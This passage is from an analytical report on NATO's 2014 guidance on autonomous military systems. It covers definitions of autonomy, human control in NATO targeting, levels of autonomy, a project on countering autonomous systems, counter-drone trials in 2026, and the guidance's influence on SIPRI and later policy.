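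Williams's advice does not cover "autonomous weapon" and "autonomous weapon system", which he calls critical legal terms and leaves outside his study. He objects to labelling a whole machine autonomous, and a treaty could instead regulate particular functions. The Red Cross definition already specifies the functions of selecting and attacking targets. In 2019 the CCW expert group also agreed that the role of autonomous functions in identifying, selecting or engaging a target was an essential characteristic of the weapons under discussion.

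A rule about functions would still need limits, because a simple prohibition on machines that select and attack targets would also cover defensive weapons that can shoot down incoming missiles or rockets under human supervision. According to Scharre, at least 30 countries had or were developing such weapons because people cannot react quickly enough. Norway's 2017 description of "fully autonomous weapons" excludes highly automatic weapons already in use, on the grounds that they operate within tight limits of space and time.

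Rules could also specify the human control that states must keep. In 2018 Article 36 considered this more productive than another British definition of the weapon, and proposed that the government explain what control people needed when identifying targets and applying force at particular places and times. This approach avoids arguments about how clever a machine must be to count as autonomous, but "control" then has to be defined, as the complaints about Britain's 2022 wording show. UNA-UK is more specific, suggesting that people should control how long and over what area a weapon operates, and should understand what will trigger an attack. Negotiators could apply those requirements to the Harpy without first agreeing whether it is autonomous.

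### Human control in NATO targeting

Mark Roorda, the Dutch marine officer, argues in chapter 7 that much of the debate about autonomous weapons focuses too narrowly on the machine. The law of armed conflict, he argues, requires the people who decide on an attack to ensure that its effects are lawful. Critics often object that a weapon cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers or judge whether civilian harm would be excessive, but Roorda replies that the law does not require the weapon itself to make these judgements.

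NATO's targeting procedure shows how they might do so. The North Atlantic Council, the alliance's main political body, approves broad sets of targets. Military staff then work through six phases:

1. analysing the commander's goals;
2. developing, checking and prioritising targets;
3. analysing which weapons or other means would be suitable;
4. assigning them to targets;
5. planning and carrying out the mission;
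6. assessing the results.

The most important moment comes when people can no longer influence the violent effects. For a cruise missile that operators can reprogram in flight, this is the last point when they can still do so, while for a machine that finds and attacks tanks by itself, it is the launch. Whoever decides at that point has to consider the current situation, the weapon's likely behaviour, what might change before it strikes, the quality of the intelligence, and the legal and operational requirements. If too much is uncertain, planners can shorten the mission, reduce the search area or restrict the weapon to targets that do not resemble anything civilian nearby. Roorda notes the paradox that commanders may restrict a sophisticated weapon more than a simple one because they find the sophisticated one harder to predict.

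This is a convincing account of how forces could lawfully use a weapon like the Harpy in some places, but it is less convincing as evidence that nothing important changes. NATO procedure normally requires forces that find an unexpected target during an operation to collect more information and obtain approval before attacking. A weapon that finds its own target after launch skips that human check. Roorda's planning measures can make a mistake less likely, but they cannot replace a person's knowledge of the particular target. They also protect civilians only if the state using the weapon follows a similarly careful procedure.

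### The range of applicable law

While Roorda concentrates on the law of armed conflict, Crootof argues that lawyers need to look well beyond it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which had 173 state parties in 2015, obliges states to check whether a new weapon would break that protocol or any other international law that applies to them. Several other bodies of law might matter:

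- Human rights law governs policing and may also apply to some operations abroad.
- The law of the sea forbids ships from threatening force or gathering intelligence while they exercise the right of innocent passage through another state's waters.
- The Outer Space Treaty bans weapons of mass destruction in orbit, and Crootof suggests that an uncontrollable autonomous weapon might count as one.
- Telecommunications and aviation treaties restrict harmful radio interference and require states to consider the safety of civil aircraft.

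Crootof acknowledges that most of these rules apply because of where or how a state uses a weapon, so a piloted warship in innocent passage would face the same restrictions as an autonomous one. The chapter is therefore more useful as a checklist for legal reviews than as evidence of a special law of autonomous weapons. It also identifies some unresolved questions, such as who is criminally responsible when such a weapon causes a war crime. Crootof expects national courts and legislatures to test answers before states agree on an international answer.

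### Choosing a level of autonomy

Erik Theunissen and Brandon Suarez, who work on aircraft navigation, apply the levels that Williams criticised. They avoid some of the problems by rating each stage of a single function separately: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and acting. On a ten-point scale, a collision-warning system is at level 4 if it suggests one manoeuvre to the pilot, and at level 7 if it carries out the manoeuvre itself and then informs the pilot.

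The choice of level affects how reliable the equipment has to be. For automatic landings, engineers set a target of no more than one catastrophic accident per billion landings, or 10⁻⁹ per landing. If a pilot can still abandon the landing at 100 feet, engineers assume this reduces the risk tenfold. The equipment then needs to achieve only 10⁻⁸, because 10⁻⁸ × 1/10 = 10⁻⁹. Without the pilot's veto, the equipment has to meet the 10⁻⁹ target alone.

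More autonomy is still sometimes safer. American F-16 fighters have a system that takes over the controls when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Its first officially reported rescue during an operation was in November 2014. For drones, Theunissen and Suarez describe two layers of protection against collisions. A remote pilot, who may know another aircraft's intentions, decides how to stay well clear of it. If a collision is less than a minute away, the drone avoids it automatically, because its radio link may have failed or the pilot may have reacted too late.

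Theunissen and Suarez conclude that people should generally keep authority over navigation when they have time to use it. They add that if armed forces intend to give machines authority over the use of weapons, they will need objective decision thresholds and measurable performance standards. Such standards would be much harder to set for attacks than for landings, where engineers can count crashes. A commander judging proportionality has to weigh civilian harm against military advantage, and Crootof points out that the two have no common measure.

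## The follow-on project and the guidance's later influence, 2015 to 2026

Kuptel and Williams recommended that the Campaign's next cycle include more detailed studies of autonomy. ACT led one in 2015–16 on how armed forces could defend themselves against unmanned autonomous systems (UAxS, where the "x" stands for ground, air or sea). Fourteen nations contributed, twice as many as contributed to the guidance.

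### The project on countering autonomous systems

A detailed plan of the project appears in CJOS COE's *Cutting the Bow Wave* (2016), the yearbook of a NATO-accredited naval centre in Norfolk. Luca Bertonati, an Italian air force officer at the centre, explains that the team wanted to learn how UAxS would change military operations, how to counter an adversary's machines and how to protect friendly ones. It planned four products:

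- a study of how the technology was likely to develop and what it would mean for military operations;
- an operational concept for countering UAxS, with a path for putting it into practice;
- a review of how nations assess new technology, including their legal, safety and reliability thresholds;
- a summary of policy gaps for senior defence officials.

ACT intended the concept to set out what NATO would need, from equipment to doctrine and training. The project covered armed and unarmed machines, and added command, communication and information systems as a fourth area, although the guidance had left out cyberspace.

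One of the team's first tasks was to agree on a definition of autonomous systems, although Kuptel and Williams had advised against trying to define them. The team had a practical reason to try, since it is hard to plan defences against autonomous systems without deciding which machines count as autonomous.

In January 2016 the project held a tabletop war game in Norfolk, using a NATO method called the Disruptive Technology Assessment Game. Organisers write cards that each describe a possible future system. Players work through short episodes from a larger military scenario and consider how these systems would change what they do. The method can identify systems that deserve attention, but it cannot show that any of them would work, because players take the descriptions on the cards as given.

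The team used the results at its next workshop, hosted by NATO's Modelling and Simulation Centre of Excellence. Building on the 2013–14 project, it defined a machine's level of autonomy by its interaction with people, including control and data links, regardless of how advanced its technology was. Its scale ran from 0 (fully controlled) to 6 (totally independent).

The team then put these levels into a "stratification matrix", with a row for each type of operation and a column for each type of unit: combat, combat support or combat service support, which includes supply and medical units. Each cell listed the suitable levels of autonomy. A planner could look up, for example, how independent a supply unit's vehicles should be in a peacekeeping mission.

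The scale provided the kind of standard that the guidance had called for but not proposed. But it had the weaknesses of single scales described in the 2015 book. It did not specify which of a machine's functions a level described, and it measured only one of Scharre's three dimensions, the command relationship. A drone that navigates alone but waits for permission to fire could be near the top of the scale for navigation and near the bottom for firing.

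The matrix reduced this problem by partly accounting for the circumstances. But the type of unit is a poor substitute for the type of decision, since a combat unit may use machines to carry ammunition as well as to attack people.

The team looked for countermeasures by listing what UAxS do, looking for weaknesses in those functions and considering how to exploit them. The simulation centre proposed testing the results with virtual robots, real command systems and a network simulator that could receive mock cyber attacks. The team also planned a second table-top game, in which the concept's developers and its future users would assess the draft.

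The finished concept does not appear to be publicly available. In 2018, Robinson listed the project among the Campaign's successes and wrote that it had developed "an overarching concept". Robinson's description of the results repeats Bertonati's description of the plan almost word for word, even mentioning the policy recommendations twice, so it is weak evidence of what the team produced. Robinson does not mention any armed force that used the concept.

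### Jamming and the drones of 2026

The guidance had made countermeasures a research priority partly because jamming might not stop machines with autonomous capabilities. Jamming drowns out the radio signals between a drone and its operator. This can disable a remotely piloted aircraft, but a drone that can finish its mission alone may not need them.

Autonomy also makes drones harder to find. In the NATO paper *New Generation of Counter UAS Systems*, Dominicus explains that early counter-drone equipment often detects the data link between the drone and its controller. This method cannot detect an autonomous drone that has no such link. Defenders can combine radar with cameras instead, but Dominicus found that such systems were not always reliable, could produce many false alarms and often needed a large staff.

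The warning applies to some autonomous machines more than others. Kuptel and Williams noted that greater autonomy could make a vehicle more dependent on data from other sensors and units, and an enemy could jam those links. A drone that navigates by satellite may also go off course if someone jams or falsifies the signals.

NATO Allied Command Transformation (ACT) returned to the problem in 2026 with a series of trials. The first took place in Romania in April, according to ACT's fact sheet *Layered Counter-UAS Initiative* (2026). Allied forces and companies tested their equipment against drones that ACT flew in imitation of Russian tactics. The initiative works in three-month cycles so that defences can keep up with the changing threat, and it draws on Ukraine's experience of Russian drone attacks.

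The second trial, in Finland in June, focused on connecting counter-drone teams in different places. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Advances Counter-UAS Integration Through LCI-X Crucible 2-26 in Finland* (2026) describes companies' work to share data between their equipment and with NATO's command systems. Real electronic interference affected the area, and the organisers used the jamming and false signals to test how the defenders' equipment performed.

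Neither account gives the share of drones that the defenders detected or stopped, or indicates how autonomous the target drones were. The trials therefore do not test the 2014 prediction, though they are good evidence that ACT considers the problem urgent.

*Scalable and Adaptable Countermeasures for Air Defence* (2026), a call for new technology for the alliance, describes attacks that combine many cheap drones with missiles and loitering munitions, which circle an area before striking. Such attacks can overload sensors and command networks even if people are steering every drone, a problem that the warning about jamming did not cover. Kuptel and Williams had also identified swarms as a research priority, but under the heading of tactics and the character of war.

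### Documented influence

Many officials and scholars were working on autonomy in the mid-2010s, so a later document may resemble the guidance without drawing on it. Citations, borrowed definitions and direct successor projects are better evidence of influence. The countering project is the clearest case, because it had the same leader and took its approach to autonomy from the earlier work.

The guidance was also known elsewhere in NATO circles. Haider and Catarrasi (2016), in *Future Unmanned System Technologies*, a white paper from the Joint Air Power Competence Centre in Germany, cite it and describe the countering concept as following on from it. They do not treat its definition as settled, noting that NATO still had no definition of an autonomous weapon, and they propose their own levels to show where automation ends and autonomy begins.

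The guidance's wording spread furthest through the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) state in a footnote to *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* that they based their definition of autonomy on one by Andrew Williams. They cite his chapter in the 2015 book, which had carried over the guidance's definition.

| Element | The 2014 guidance | SIPRI, 2017 |
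|---|---|---|
| What acts | A system, platform or software | A machine |
| What it does | Completes a task without human intervention | Executes one or more tasks without human input |
| How it does so | Through behaviour resulting from the interaction of programming with the external environment | Through interactions of programming with the environment |
| Typical behaviours | Reasoning, problem solving, adaptation, self-direction and learning | None listed |
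| Contrast with automated functions | Included alongside the definition | Discussed separately, as a disputed distinction |

The two omissions make SIPRI's definition broader. The Harpy, for instance, would count as autonomous under SIPRI's version even if it only follows fixed rules. Under the guidance, its status is disputed because it may only follow such rules. The broad definition suited Boulanin and Verbruggen's survey of autonomous functions across the world's arsenals. Their dataset contained 381 weapons and unarmed military systems.

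In another passage, Boulanin and Verbruggen explain that people may control some functions and not others, depending on the complexity of the mission, the operating environment and regulatory constraints. Kuptel and Williams had listed nearly the same factors in their definition in the guidance, but the SIPRI passage has no footnote crediting them.

Boulanin and Verbruggen were less careful when they attributed to Williams the view that an autonomous system is one that can understand "higher-level intent and direction". This was the British Ministry of Defence's definition, and they credited the ministry with almost identical words two pages later. A reader who relied on the first passage would think Williams had set a far higher threshold for autonomy than the guidance did.

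SIPRI's report, written for diplomats in the CCW talks, advised them to discuss "autonomy in weapon systems" instead of autonomous weapons as a general category, and to examine how autonomy changes human control instead of concentrating on "full" autonomy. Kuptel and Williams had given defence ministries similar advice. The guidance may plausibly have influenced the CCW expert group through SIPRI's report. In 2019 the group agreed on the importance of autonomous functions in selecting and engaging targets, but there is no documented link between that agreement and SIPRI's advice.

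The guidance was one of several works that treated autonomy at the level of functions. Boulanin and Verbruggen cite a 2014 paper from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research when they argue that autonomy is best understood this way. In a paper for the US Army War College's Strategic Studies Institute, Caton also proposed treating autonomy as a function instead of a fixed property of a system. What the guidance in particular contributed to SIPRI's report was the wording of the definition.

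Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland paid for the SIPRI study, and all four had contributed to or observed the Campaign's autonomy project. This suggests that these governments had a lasting interest in the subject, but it does not show that one project led to the other.

There is no comparable evidence of influence on the Red Cross, on national military doctrine or on the working papers that states submit to the CCW. When the 2015 book was published, the head of ACT expected it to be as successful as the first volume in its series, which had nearly 4,000 downloads and was required reading on several NATO and national courses. But the first volume's readership is weak evidence of how many officials read the second.

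### Parallels in later policy

NATO has since adopted its own policy. NATO's plan for autonomous systems, summarised publicly in 2022, applies the alliance's six principles for the responsible use of artificial intelligence (AI) to autonomous systems that rely on it. The principles are:

- lawfulness;
- responsibility and accountability;
- explainability and traceability;
- reliability;
- governability;
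- reducing bias.

Traceability resembles the guidance's recommendation to make machines auditable and retain their data. The plan also aims to win public trust, as Kuptel and Williams had hoped to do through openness. It adds a concern that adversaries might use disinformation to turn the public against military autonomy.

The published summary does not credit the guidance and uses different language. It uses the term "autonomous systems" freely, and allies are expected to manage "different levels of autonomy". One of its goals is for allies to develop a shared understanding of what autonomous systems are, which the guidance was meant to provide eight years earlier. The guidance evidently had not settled the question within NATO.

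The United States launched a non-binding political declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy in February 2023. It calls for legal reviews, methods that defence personnel can audit and the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The first two match the guidance's legal recommendations, and the third resembles its principle that people should be able to adjust their control over a machine. But the US government had its own earlier source for such ideas, Directive 3000.09.

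Two of the CCW's 11 guiding principles of 2019 closely parallel the 2014 guidance. One affirms that international humanitarian law, or the law of armed conflict, continues to apply fully to all weapon systems. The guidance had recommended that states affirm this for autonomous systems. The other warns against attributing human characteristics to the technology, as Kuptel and Williams had warned about applying human concepts such as autonomy and intelligence to machines. The first parallel is weak evidence of influence, because the duty to review new weapons under existing law dates from 1977. The second is more distinctive, but critics of the term "autonomous" had made the same point independently.

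The November 2026 review conference decided to start drafting an instrument. This resembles the legal panel's 2014 advice that states develop shared norms on how autonomous systems must perform, but years of negotiation and campaigning explain the decision better than that advice does.

### The Campaign's later projects

The Campaign's series on autonomy ended with the countering project. Robinson lists nine projects for 2017–18, on subjects such as logistics, medical support and hybrid warfare, and none is mainly about autonomous systems.

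The campaign's 2022–23 cycle had eight projects, including "Artificial Intelligence Enabled Sensor Fusion", according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's fact sheet *Multinational Capability Development Campaign* (2023). Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors, such as cameras and radar, into a single picture. HUN-REN SZTAKI, a Hungarian research institute, describes its work on the project with two military bodies in *AI enabled sensor fusion*. The partners planned to test different combinations of sensors, build a demonstrator and write a manual on using the technique.

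The new project fell within the scope of the 2014 guidance, which had covered sensor management and information processing as well as weapons. But the available descriptions of the project do not mention the earlier work, and the planned manual was technical, while the guidance dealt mainly with policy.

The Campaign was still producing documents in the mid-2020s. In December 2024, the British government added a publication on command and control between allies to its online collection, *Multinational Capability Development Campaign (MCDC)* (2017). According to the Partnership for Peace Consortium's May information paper, *Train while you fight* (2025), the 2025–26 cycle had 11 projects. Germany, with ACT and the United Kingdom, led one on how armed forces can keep training during a war. Its provisional timetable ran to a meeting in October 2026.
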